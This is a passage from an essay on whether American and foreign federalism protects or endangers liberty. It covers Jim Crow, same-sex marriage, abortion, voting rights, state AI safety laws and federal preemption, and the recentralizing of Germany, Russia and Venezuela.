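*Is Federalism Tainted by Slavery and Jim Crow?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compares what the states did with what a single national policy would probably have been. In 1787 nearly every state still allowed slavery, so a national policy would likely have made it legal everywhere. Slavery's supporters also had more power in Congress than its opponents for most of the years before 1860.

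The post makes the same case about the years from roughly 1880 to 1940, citing evidence that the national government also discriminated where it had full control. Congress governed the District of Columbia, which had its own Jim Crow policies. President Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated the civil service, and national law shut out most Chinese immigrants. The post infers that a national policy on race would have been slightly milder than the South's and far harsher than the North's, and that northern Black people would probably have lost the vote.

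The migrants would then have had nowhere better to go, and northern politicians would have had less electoral reason to support civil rights. *Federalism and the Demise of Prescriptive Racism in the United States* (1995) attributes President Truman's 1948 victories in key industrial states outside the South to those states' racial makeup.

This is the best reply to Riker, because it shows that his argument depends on a friendly national majority. But it takes the South's influence in Congress as given, and much of that influence came from state control of voting. If national officials had kept registering Black voters, as the army did after the Civil War, southern members of Congress would have had to answer to them, and the national policy of 1910 might have been quite different. So the post makes a strong case that northern states were a valuable refuge, but a weaker case that the country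 was better off letting Mississippi decide who could vote.

The national government's bad record does not make the states safer by comparison, either. *Federalism and Freedom* (2001) argues that a plausible defense of federalism has to rest on what self-governing states can add, not just on the assumption that the national government is the more likely oppressor.

### Comparing countries

Inman (2012), in *Federalism's Values and the Value of Federalism*, grouped 73 countries by whether they were democracies or dictatorships and whether they were federal or unitary, then compared them on eleven measures of economic performance, democracy and rights. Democracies that left more policy to local governments protected property, civil and political rights better, and provinces with constitutional standing helped keep policy local. He found no evidence that adding provinces or local powers to a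 dictatorship improved anything. These findings fit Riker's point about Brazil, but they also give Madison some support in countries that already hold free elections.

Research on whether federalism helps democracies survive is less encouraging. Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm studied countries around the world from 1975 to 2015 and found that federalism and similar ways of dispersing power made democracies less stable after civil wars. Only direct limits on rulers, such as independent courts, consistently helped democracies last, both after wars and in peaceful countries.

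Neither study can isolate the effect of federalism. The world has only about two dozen federations, and many, such as India and Nigeria, are large, divided countries that would be hard to govern under any constitution. Countries also choose federalism partly because of those divisions, so a bad outcome may be due to the divisions, and a good one to whatever made a compromise possible. *Federalism as Compared to What?* addresses a further difficulty, separating federalism from decentralization. Denmark is a unitary country, yet its local governments do most of the public spending. If Inman's result comes from leaving policy to local governments, a country like Denmark could get much of the benefit without being a federation.

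Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, note that researchers studying what stops elected leaders from weakening democracy have written less about federalism than about parties or the separation of powers. *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* finds that federalism does not protect democracy, except perhaps in unusual circumstances, because the two levels of government are too entangled for either to insulate itself from the other. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) describes federalism as a constraint that works only under certain conditions.

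Comparing provinces within one federation avoids some of these problems, since they share a constitution. In Switzerland, the canton of Vaud gave women the vote in 1959, twelve years before Swiss men agreed to let women vote nationally. Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote on cantonal matters until the national supreme court ordered it to in 1990. Swiss federalism gave women in Vaud their rights early but delayed them by nearly twenty years in Appenzell, so the harm isn't limited to the American South.

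### State constitutions as a second source of rights

By the 1970s the US Supreme Court had become more conservative, and Justice William Brennan feared that it was narrowing individual rights. In a 1977 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, he urged state judges to use their own constitutions to protect rights more strongly than the Court did. If a state court rests its decision entirely on the state constitution, the US Supreme Court normally has no power to overturn it. States must still respect the rights guaranteed by the national Constitution, so their residents get whichever protection is stronger.

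Amar uses the phrase "double source of protection" for this idea. It resembles Madison's double security, but it does not depend on the states fighting the national government.

Two southern cases show how state courts can protect people when the US Supreme Court does not. In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's school funding system, which left poor districts with much less money than rich ones. In 1989 the Texas Supreme Court struck it down under the state's constitution. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy, and in 1998 Georgia's Supreme Court struck it down.

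State constitutions give minorities only limited protection from a majority, because voters can change them fairly easily. In May 2008 California's Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and that November about 52 percent of voters amended the constitution to stop them. Voters can also remove state judges. Iowa's Supreme Court unanimously allowed same-sex marriage in 2009, and the following year voters removed all three justices on the ballot.

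### Marriage, 1996 to 2015

National politicians tried to settle the question of same-sex marriage before any state had allowed it. In 1996, after a court in Hawaii suggested that the state might have to allow it, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by 342 to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. The act denied national recognition to same-sex marriages and let states refuse to recognize those performed in other states. It didn't stop states from performing them, because marriage was a matter of state law.

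Massachusetts used that freedom in November 2003, when its highest court ruled, four to three, that the state constitution gave same-sex couples the right to marry. Weddings began the next May. In November 2004 voters in eleven states approved constitutional bans. President George W. Bush backed a national ban, but Congress did not pass it. Barney Frank, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, argued that the states should decide, and Governing reports that someone compared him to Strom Thurmond, the segregationist senator.

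People in other states could observe the Massachusetts marriages, and the disasters that opponents had predicted did not follow. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 42 percent in 2004 to 60 percent in 2015, though opinion was already changing before 2004 and nobody knows how much Massachusetts contributed. In 2012 Maine, Maryland and Washington became the first states where voters approved same-sex marriage.

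Here federalism protected a minority from a hostile national majority, as the Volokh Conspiracy post argues it often does for gays and lesbians. But it protected only those who lived in, or could move to, a state that allowed same-sex marriage. About a dozen states, including Texas, Michigan and North Dakota, were still enforcing bans when the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. A couple in Detroit had to wait for that ruling, which came eleven years after couples in Boston could marry.

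### Abortion since 2022

For almost fifty years, a national right to abortion limited what states could do, until the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision removed it in June 2022. By 2025, nine of the eleven former Confederate states and several others, including Idaho and Indiana, banned abortion throughout pregnancy or from about six weeks, with narrow exceptions. Most Americans tell pollsters that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, so these bans look like Riker's pattern of local governments enforcing what the national majority rejects.

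Supporters of abortion rights won some victories through state constitutions. The Kansas Supreme Court found a right to abortion in the state constitution in 2019, and in August 2022 voters in this conservative state refused, by about 59 to 41 percent, to remove it. Voters in Michigan, California and Vermont added a right to abortion that November. In Ohio, legislators tried to raise the share of the vote needed to amend the constitution from a simple majority to 60 percent. Voters rejected the change in August 2023, and in November about 57 percent approved an amendment protecting abortion rights. In 2024 similar measures passed in seven states, including Missouri, and failed in three, including Florida, where the measure got 57 percent of the vote but needed 60.

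These votes complicate Riker's argument, which was about local majorities who defied the nation. In Ohio and Missouri, the legislature had defied the state's own voters. Those voters could override it because both states let citizens put constitutional amendments on the ballot by petition. Of the former Confederate states, only Arkansas and Florida now allow this. A majority in Texas or Georgia that disliked its state's ban would have to elect a different legislature.

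A national rule would not necessarily protect abortion either. In May 2022 a bill to guarantee access won only 49 votes in the Senate, where small states have as many seats as large ones. Before 1973, New York and a few other states had legalized most early abortions. A law acceptable to the whole country at that time would probably have been stricter than theirs.

### The Voting Rights Act after *Callais*

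Voting is the hardest test for federalism's defenders, because people use the vote to protect their other liberties. Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* calls the United States an outlier for giving states control over core democratic institutions, including districting and election administration. Since 2013 the Supreme Court has returned to the states much of the control that the Voting Rights Act took from them.

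In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out the formula that decided which places needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. The same day, Texas announced that it would enforce a strict voter identification law that the approval process had blocked. North Carolina soon passed a law that cut early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2016, after finding that legislators had asked for data on which voting methods each race used and then restricted the ones Black voters used most.

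Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center, a voting rights group, found in 2024 that the turnout gap between white and nonwhite voters had grown almost twice as fast in places that once needed approval as in similar places elsewhere. Many things affect turnout, but one would expect this result if advance approval had been doing some good.

That left Section 2, which lets voters sue over racial discrimination in voting anywhere in the country. In 2021 the Court made the law harder to use against rules on how people vote, such as limits on who may deliver a ballot. In 2023 the Court surprised many lawyers by upholding a Section 2 ruling against Alabama, where more than a quarter of the people were Black but only one of seven House districts had a Black majority. Louisiana, where about a third of the people are Black, drew a second majority-Black district after losing a similar case,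 and other voters sued over the new district.

The Court sided with them, six to three, in *Louisiana v. Callais* in April 2026. It held that the new district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, and read Section 2 to cover only maps where the evidence strongly suggests deliberate discrimination. Congress had rewritten the section in 1982 so that voters wouldn't have to prove intent. A legislature can now answer that it was trying to hurt Democrats, not Black people, and federal courts have refused since 2019 to hear complaints about partisan maps. In the Deep South, where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans, the two motives are very hard to tell apart.

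The ban on literacy tests and the right to sue over provable discrimination survive. But advance approval is gone in practice, and the protection against maps that dilute minority votes is much weaker than it was. In 2019 and 2021 the House passed bills to restore advance approval, but the Senate passed neither.

Some states have stepped in. California, New York and even Virginia, which was once under national supervision itself, have their own voting rights acts. New York's requires some local governments to get approval before they change their election rules. State courts can also strike down partisan maps, as Pennsylvania's did in 2018. North Carolina's did the same in 2022 but reversed itself a year later, after an election changed the court's majority. These protections apply only within the states that adopt them, and Mississippi has not adopted a voting rights act.

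### How much of it was the South

Martha Derthick, another scholar of federalism, wrote in 1987 that it had suffered from "the burden of the South's deviant social system" (quoted in Glaser 2023). On this view, Riker mistook a regional evil for a fault in the constitution.

Federalism cannot explain why racial politics differed from state to state, because it was the same everywhere. Minnesota and Mississippi had the same constitutional powers in 1950, but only Mississippi ran a racial caste system. The South itself also varied. *Federalism and the Demise of Prescriptive Racism in the United States* reports that Black people made up 36.6 percent of the population in the four states that Thurmond carried as a segregationist presidential candidate in 1948, against 22.7 percent in the rest of the South. White Southern voters seem to have supported him most where they had the most power to lose.

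But federalism does explain why white Mississippians could keep Black citizens from voting between 1890 and 1965 despite the Fifteenth Amendment, and why their senators could block national laws against lynching. That part of Riker's argument applies beyond race and the South, including to women in Appenzell and Idaho.

Federalism has also hurt poor people who need health insurance. President Obama's health care law expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the expansion. Ten states were still refusing in 2025, seven in the former Confederacy plus Kansas, Wisconsin and Wyoming. Magazinnik's slides cite Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who argues that state bills based on a conservative group's model laws did more to dismantle Obama's law than the failed attempts to repeal it in Congress. They also cite Jamila Michener's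 finding that Medicaid recipients were less likely to register and vote in states that had recently cut benefits. Her evidence is a correlation, but it suggests that a state's policy can weaken the political voice of the people best placed to object to it.

Riker's claim therefore seems about half right. The motive and the scale of the harm came from the South, but federalism gave it the opportunity. Between 1964 and 2013, national law reduced that opportunity by setting a minimum that no state could go below, and the states' freedom to exceed it did a good deal for liberty, in Massachusetts and even in Georgia. Riker's argument is stronger wherever that minimum is gone. Losing it matters most in voting. Women in Ohio who lost the right to an abortion could help vote it back, but Jackson Giles, whom Alabama kept off the voter rolls in 1903, could not vote for anyone who would restore his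 right to vote.

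## From 1974 on: whether competition among states lowers or raises standards

National law can set a minimum and let states go further. States might use that freedom to protect people better, or they might compete for business by doing no more than the minimum. Scholars have argued about this for decades, and since 2025 the same question has come up repeatedly in the dispute over who should regulate AI.

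The hopeful view is Justice Louis Brandeis's picture of the states as laboratories. In 1932 he defended an odd experiment, an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice and let the state refuse one to a newcomer if existing companies already met the demand. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis argued in dissent that Oklahoma should be free to try the law and find out whether it was wise.

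The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman objected in "Risk Taking and Reelection" (1980) that politicians would rather copy an experiment than pay for one. Suppose testing a policy costs a state $10 million, and a success would be worth $2 million to each of the fifty states. The country would gain $90 million, but the state that ran the test would lose $8 million, so each state waits for another to go first. Politicians who sponsor a failed test may also lose the next election. If she is right, states will try too few new policies, and mostly safe ones.

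### The race to the bottom

A more pessimistic theory holds that states undercut each other by lowering their standards. In this theory, they face a prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none did.

Suppose Indiana and Ohio must each choose a strict or a lax rule on water pollution. Clean water is worth 3 to a state's residents. If only one state is lax, it draws factories worth 5 away from the other. Indiana's result comes first in each pair:

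| | Ohio strict | Ohio lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Indiana strict** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Indiana lax** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Indiana does better by being lax whether Ohio is strict (5 rather than 3) or lax (0 rather than −2). Ohio faces the same choice, so both go lax and get 0, when they could have had 3 each by both being strict. A national minimum standard would solve the problem.

But if the factories are worth only 2, a lax state gains 2 and gives up water worth 3, so both states stay strict. The race happens only when the business a lax rule attracts is worth more to the state than the protection it gives up.

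William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race among states to lower standards in company law. An American company can incorporate in any state without moving its offices, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware got about a quarter of its tax revenue from the companies it registered. Cary said it had weakened shareholders' rights to please managers, who largely decide where to incorporate. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

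Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would struggle to raise money, and rivals could buy them cheaply and fire the managers. States would therefore compete to write laws that investors liked.

The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies incorporated in Delaware had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was small and had faded. A recent case seems to fit Cary's account better. In January 2024 a Delaware judge voided Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. In March 2025, worried that other companies would follow, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit whoever controls the company.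 Winter could answer that Tesla's shareholders had voted for the move to Texas.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made a similar argument about pollution in 1992. The residents who get a factory's jobs also breathe its smoke. If they accept more smoke because they value the wages more, a lax standard serves them better than a stricter national rule. He relied on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many small communities compete for investment and each picks the standard that suits its residents best. He added that a national pollution rule wouldn't end the competition, because states could cut taxes or worker protections instead.

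Revesz accepted that national rules make sense when smoke drifts into another state, whose residents get none of the wages from the industry producing it. The model also fails if states depend on taxing business, since they may then accept too much pollution to keep the revenue. John List and Shelby Gerking found in 2000 that there was no race to the bottom after President Reagan gave states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s. This only partly supports Revesz, because national minimum standards were still in force.

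### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect. When a large, rich market such as California sets a strict rule, firms may find it easiest to follow that rule everywhere.

It depends on several conditions. Firms must need the state's customers too much to leave. The rule must cover whatever they sell in the state, wherever they make it, or they could escape by moving the factory. The state needs officials who can enforce the rule. And selling one strict version everywhere must cost less than making two, which is true when

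c × N < F

c is the extra cost of making each unit to the strict standard, N is the number of units the firm sells elsewhere, and F is the cost of keeping a separate version. Suppose a cleaner exhaust system adds $100 to a car, the firm sells a million cars a year outside California, and a separate version would cost $150 million a year. The firm would fit the system everywhere, because that would cost only $100 million. If the system added $1,000 to each car, the firm would make two versions.

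National law must also permit the rule. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver, and since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards. More than a dozen have, which makes the market for cars that meet them much larger.

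Even so, automakers sold separate California versions of many models for decades. Other states and then Congress copied the strict rules into law, which spread them at least as much as automakers' own decisions did.

The waivers are now in doubt. In 2025 Congress revoked California's authority to end sales of new gasoline-powered cars after 2035. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota, General Motors and other companies had lobbied for relief, and that California's lawsuit over the repeal was still pending in September 2026. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, under a law that lets the Senate repeal agency rules by a simple majority. On September 2 a judge in Washington blocked this, at least temporarily, and ordered the agency to undo its action. If the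 agency wins, Shepardson writes, California could lose its power over tailpipe emissions indefinitely, because a later president could not easily restore it.

The companies' opposition also shows a limit of Vogel's theory. A rule about which cars people may buy does not spread the way a rule about a part can, because an automaker can put a cleaner exhaust system in every car it sells but can't make Texans buy electric cars.

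### State laws on AI

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted a comparable law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

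Stricter bills were vetoed or weakened. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that across the states through June 2026, the toughest proposals stalled while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Rose-Ackerman would have expected this, but some politicians gain from going first. The main sponsors of the California and New York laws both announced campaigns for Congress in October 2025.

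AI models meet Vogel's conditions better than cars do. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and people in Ohio can read a safety plan it publishes for California, so c × N is close to zero. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its New York customers. Fortune (2026) reports that such laws increasingly act as national standards.

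That probably gives the states too much credit for what companies do, since the leading developers had published safety plans before any law required it. The laws mainly make it harder for developers to drop the plans when they become inconvenient. Data centers, however, have to be built somewhere, so a state can attract them with weak rules or low taxes. The race to the bottom is therefore a better guide to how states will treat them.

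### Attempts to override the states

Many AI companies and their allies want preemption, in which national law displaces state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

Republican governors rarely opposed President Trump in 2025, but seventeen of them signed a letter against this ban. The ban would have blocked their own states' laws, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians against AI copies of their voices. Madison expected all the states to unite against an attack on their powers, and they nearly did here, probably because the ban would have affected Tennessee as much as California.

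After a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), which also reports objections from California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also asked for a draft national law that would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

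The order could still discourage states from passing new laws. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, point out that the order tied federal funding, including broadband grants, to how states regulated AI. The White House framework of March 2026 was milder. It left fraud, consumer protection and child safety to the states and made no explicit threat to funding, but the December order remained in force. Ko and Stroud call the result "managed federalism", in which states keep the legal power to act but have good reason not to use it.

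One of Ko and Stroud's examples is Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed safety and transparency duties for AI developers. His bill won unanimous support in committee, then failed after national officials and industry opposed it. Their main example is Arizona, where interest in a rule on labeling deceptive AI media faded after the order. Ko and Stroud took part in early discussions of that rule, and they caution that the order may be only part of the reason. The threat did not work everywhere, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, but it may have worked best on legislatures run by the president's party.

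Support in Congress for overriding the states weakened during 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best national safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

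According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the sponsors rewrote the bill as the FRONTIER Act in July and limited its override of state laws to the catastrophic risks it covered. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws.

By December there were three serious bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that none of them would override stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,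 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### One rule or many

The strongest argument for a national rule is that the harm crosses state lines. If a developer in Nevada releases a model that helps someone attack a hospital in Maine, patients in Maine suffer while Nevada's voters get the jobs. Even Revesz accepted national rules in this situation. National security is another reason for a national rule, because states have no spy agencies to learn how foreign governments use these models and can't negotiate limits with China. The national government has also begun to control some model releases.

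The other argument is the cost of complying with different state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on December 1, 2026, where Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. States may also define AI products differently. He warned that small businesses would suffer most, and that some services might leave states where compliance became too hard.

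Of these arguments, spillovers and security justify a national minimum, which states could exceed. Only the cost of differing rules justifies a maximum, and a minimum would do little to reduce that cost. At the debate, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts between state and national law. This would help if Congress set its minimum high enough that few states wanted more, but it would not help a company that faces conflicting demands from Utah's law and California's.

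Fiefia argued at the debate that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the national government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He also objected to a three-year ban on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while the tests and qualified assessors that a national system needs would take years to build. Until then, neither level of government would have working rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported the July bill but raised the same concern in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, asking that state laws stay in force until their replacements are ready. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

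The argument that states can serve as laboratories is weaker for AI than for most subjects. Brandeis assumed that one state's experiment would not endanger the others, but a dangerous AI model can harm people in every state. And if companies follow California's rule everywhere, there is no state without the rule to compare against, so it is hard to tell whether it worked.

### Good policy and liberty

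Cary, Winter, Revesz and Vogel all asked which arrangement produces better rules. A state can have excellent pollution standards and still jail its critics, and competition for factories gives it little reason to stop jailing them.

The contest over standards affects a community's freedom to rule itself in more than one way. A national limit on how strict state standards can be would stop Californians from adopting the protections they voted for. But when companies follow California's rule everywhere, Texans live under a law made by legislators they can't vote out, whereas Congress at least includes members from Texas.

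State AI laws can also violate individual rights. In 2024 California banned the distribution of certain deceptive AI-made content around elections. A man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad turned to the national government for help, as Hamilton had advised people wronged by a state to do. He sued in federal court, and in August 2025 a judge struck the law down for violating freedom of speech.

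For people who mainly fear national tyranny, how Washington overrides the states matters more than whether a single national rule would be better. Congress can displace state laws openly, and voters can punish the members who do it. The July 2025 vote suggests that this restraint can work. The December order put pressure on states without a vote in Congress, and Ko and Stroud argue that a president could use the same methods on subjects unrelated to AI.

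## 2000–2022: recentralized federations and authoritarian provinces

President Trump's order on AI pressured states but left their governments in place. Leaders of other federations have taken over subnational governments. The constitutions of Germany in the 1930s, Russia after 2000 and Venezuela after 2008 all gave Länder, regions or states their own powers, but none of those governments stopped the takeover.

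### Germany, 1932–1934

Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, commanded about 90,000 police. The national army had only 100,000 men, the most the Treaty of Versailles allowed, so Prussia came much closer than most states do to matching the force of its national government. Its government was far weaker politically. In April 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won a majority in the Prussian parliament, and the Social Democrats and their partners stayed in office as caretakers only because nobody else could form a government.

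Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president take emergency measures to restore public order. President Hindenburg signed a decree on July 14 and left the date blank. Three days later, a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian city next to Hamburg, ended in street fighting that killed 18 people. Papen, who had lifted a ban on the Nazi storm troopers the month before, used the violence as his pretext. The decree, published in the national law gazette as Reichsgesetzblatt's *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), made him commissioner for Prussia, with all the powers of its prime minister. Severing said he would yield only to force, according to the news agency JTA's *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932). That afternoon, Papen's newly appointed police chief and two officers led Severing out of his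 office.

The Social Democrats had decided four days earlier not to fight. They expected a clash between the police and the army to start a civil war, and with more than five million people unemployed, a general strike looked hopeless. Weimarer Republik's *July 1932* adds that the labor movement was divided and the army was determined to crush any revolt. Bavaria and Baden saw the danger to themselves and joined Prussia's lawsuit, but the suit did not hinder Papen while it was pending. Some of the people with most to fear were not yet alarmed. According to JTA's headline, the Central Union, a leading organization of German Jews, said Papen's action was not a move toward Hitlerism.

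The court ruled in October that the president could temporarily transfer Prussia's powers to a commissioner but could not permanently remove its government. According to Weimarer Republik's *October 1932*, this approved the takeover in practice because the commissioners carried on as before. They had already replaced police chiefs and senior officials loyal to the republic. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his minister Hermann Göring took charge of the police force that Papen had purged and added about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly Nazi storm troopers and SS men.

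Nazis took control of the other Länder within days of the national election of March 5, 1933. A decree issued after the Reichstag fire let the national government take over any Land that failed to keep order. Nazis created disorder in the streets, and the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, then appointed commissioners to run the police. Bavaria gave in on March 9. Nazis controlled most of the Land governments by the time the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws alone, reached the chamber that represented the Länder. The chamber let it pass.

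The Nazis rewrote the law on the Länder only after that. On March 31, 1933, they reallocated the seats in each Land parliament to match the national vote, excluding the Communists, and provided that dissolving the national parliament would also dissolve the Land parliaments (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1933). A week later, Reichsgesetzblatt's *Zweites Gesetz zur Gleichschaltung der Länder mit dem Reich* (1933) allowed governors proposed by Hitler to appoint and dismiss Land governments outside Prussia. In January 1934 a third law, Reichsgesetzblatt's *Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire* (1934), abolished the Land parliaments. Its stated justification was a referendum and a one-party election that had supposedly shown the "inseparable inner unity" of the German people.

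### Russia, 2000–2004

In the 1990s Russia's governors gained much independence from a weak and nearly bankrupt national government. Vladimir Putin began to reverse this within a week of his inauguration in May 2000. He grouped Russia's 89 regions into seven federal districts and put a presidential envoy over each district. Five of the seven envoys came from the army, the police or the security services. The envoys' main task was to regain control of prosecutors, tax inspectors and other national officials in the regions, many of whom had come to depend on the governors for offices and apartments. In 2001 the governors also lost their say over who ran the police in their regions.

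Putin next proposed to fill the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, with full-time delegates. They would replace the governors and speakers of regional legislatures, who had sat there by right since 1996. Their seats let them block national laws and gave them immunity from prosecution. The governors voted the proposal down, but they feared the lower house would override them, so they accepted a compromise that let them leave gradually by the start of 2002. Another law allowed the president to remove a governor who defied court rulings.

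Putin also centralized tax revenue. Starting in 2001, the national government kept all value-added tax, which it had previously shared with the regions, and within a few years the regions' share of total tax revenue fell from about half to about 40 percent.

Putin ended the election of governors last. In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Ten days after the siege ended, Putin announced that he would nominate governors himself and that regional legislatures would confirm them. He could dissolve a legislature that repeatedly rejected his nominee. The change had little to do with the security failures at Beslan, but the Federation Council approved it almost unanimously. Four years earlier, governors had seats in the Federation Council and would have voted on the change themselves.

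The governors could have caused Putin serious trouble by acting together in 2000, but their personal interests kept them from doing so. A law passed in 2001 let many of them run for a third term, prosecutors could open a case against anyone who resisted, and after 2004 Putin reappointed most of those in office. This is a weakness in the theory that states protect themselves by threatening to retaliate together. De Figueiredo and Weingast treat each state as a single actor with a stake in its own powers, but a Russian governor could give up his region's powers and keep his job. A governor who faced a term limit or angry voters was better off being appointed by Putin.

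Few Russians saw the governors as defenders of liberty. Mintimer Shaimiev, for example, had won reelection as president of Tatarstan in 1996 without an opponent. Regional leaders who had spent the 1990s weakening local courts, newspapers and opposition parties had few independent allies left when they needed support.

### Venezuela, 2008–2009

Venezuela's states first lost their representation in the Senate, which Hugo Chávez's 1999 constitution abolished. In November 2002 he sent troops to take over the Caracas metropolitan police, which answered to an opposition mayor. The Supreme Court ordered him to return control to the mayor. In 2004 his allies enlarged that court from 20 justices to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. The national government took over the Caracas police again in 2008, while one of Chávez's allies was mayor.

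That November the opposition won five of the 22 governorships at stake, including those of the populous states of Zulia, Miranda and Carabobo, and Antonio Ledezma was elected metropolitan mayor of Caracas. Chávez did not annul these results, but in March 2009 the National Assembly let the national government take back ports, airports and highways that the states had run since the 1990s. Chávez sent the navy to the ports of Maracaibo and Puerto Cabello, which earned money for Zulia and Carabobo, and threatened to jail governors who resisted. In April the Assembly created the post of head of government for the capital, to be filled by the president. The appointee took over most of Ledezma's budget, staff and duties. He remained mayor, and in July he went on hunger strike to get money for his employees' wages.

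The governors had few ways to fight back. Their parties had boycotted the 2005 elections for the Assembly, so they had almost no votes there, and the Supreme Court was no longer independent. Their states depended mainly on a fixed share of the national budget. The government reduced what they received by basing its 2008 budget on an oil price of $35 a barrel, selling the oil for more than twice as much, and putting much of the difference into funds it did not have to share with the states.

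### Which powers went first

| | Germany | Russia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | 1919–1920 | from 2001 | oil money always national; ports taken in 2009 |
| **Police** | Prussia 1932, other Länder 1933 | 2001 | Caracas 2002 (reversed) and 2008 |
| **Seats in the upper house** | 1934 | 2000–2002 | 1999 |
| **Choice of leaders** | Prussia 1932, other Länder 1933 | 2004 | Caracas only, 2009 |
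| **Regional elections** | 1933–1934 | 2004, for governors | continued |

Democratic politicians moved Germany's income tax from the Länder to the national government after the First World War. They had good reason to, since the national government had to pay for the war. By 1932 the Länder depended on payments from Berlin. Brutus had expected that a national government with the power to tax would gain almost every other power. None of these three countries proves him right, but in all of them the regions depended on national money before they lost the power to choose their leaders.

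These leaders did not all take power from regional governments in the same order. Papen took over Prussia's police and top offices on the same day, while Putin spent more than four years tightening supervision of the regions, removing governors from the upper house and centralizing taxes before he changed regional elections. None of them began by canceling regional elections, and Chávez never needed to. Someone who watches only for canceled elections will therefore notice a takeover late.

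The takeover succeeded in all three countries, so these cases can't show that a region which kept its money and police would have survived. Prussia had an armed force and did not use it. It might have lost if it had fought, but the other Länder governments then had to face Hitler without Prussia.

### How provincial rulers keep outsiders out

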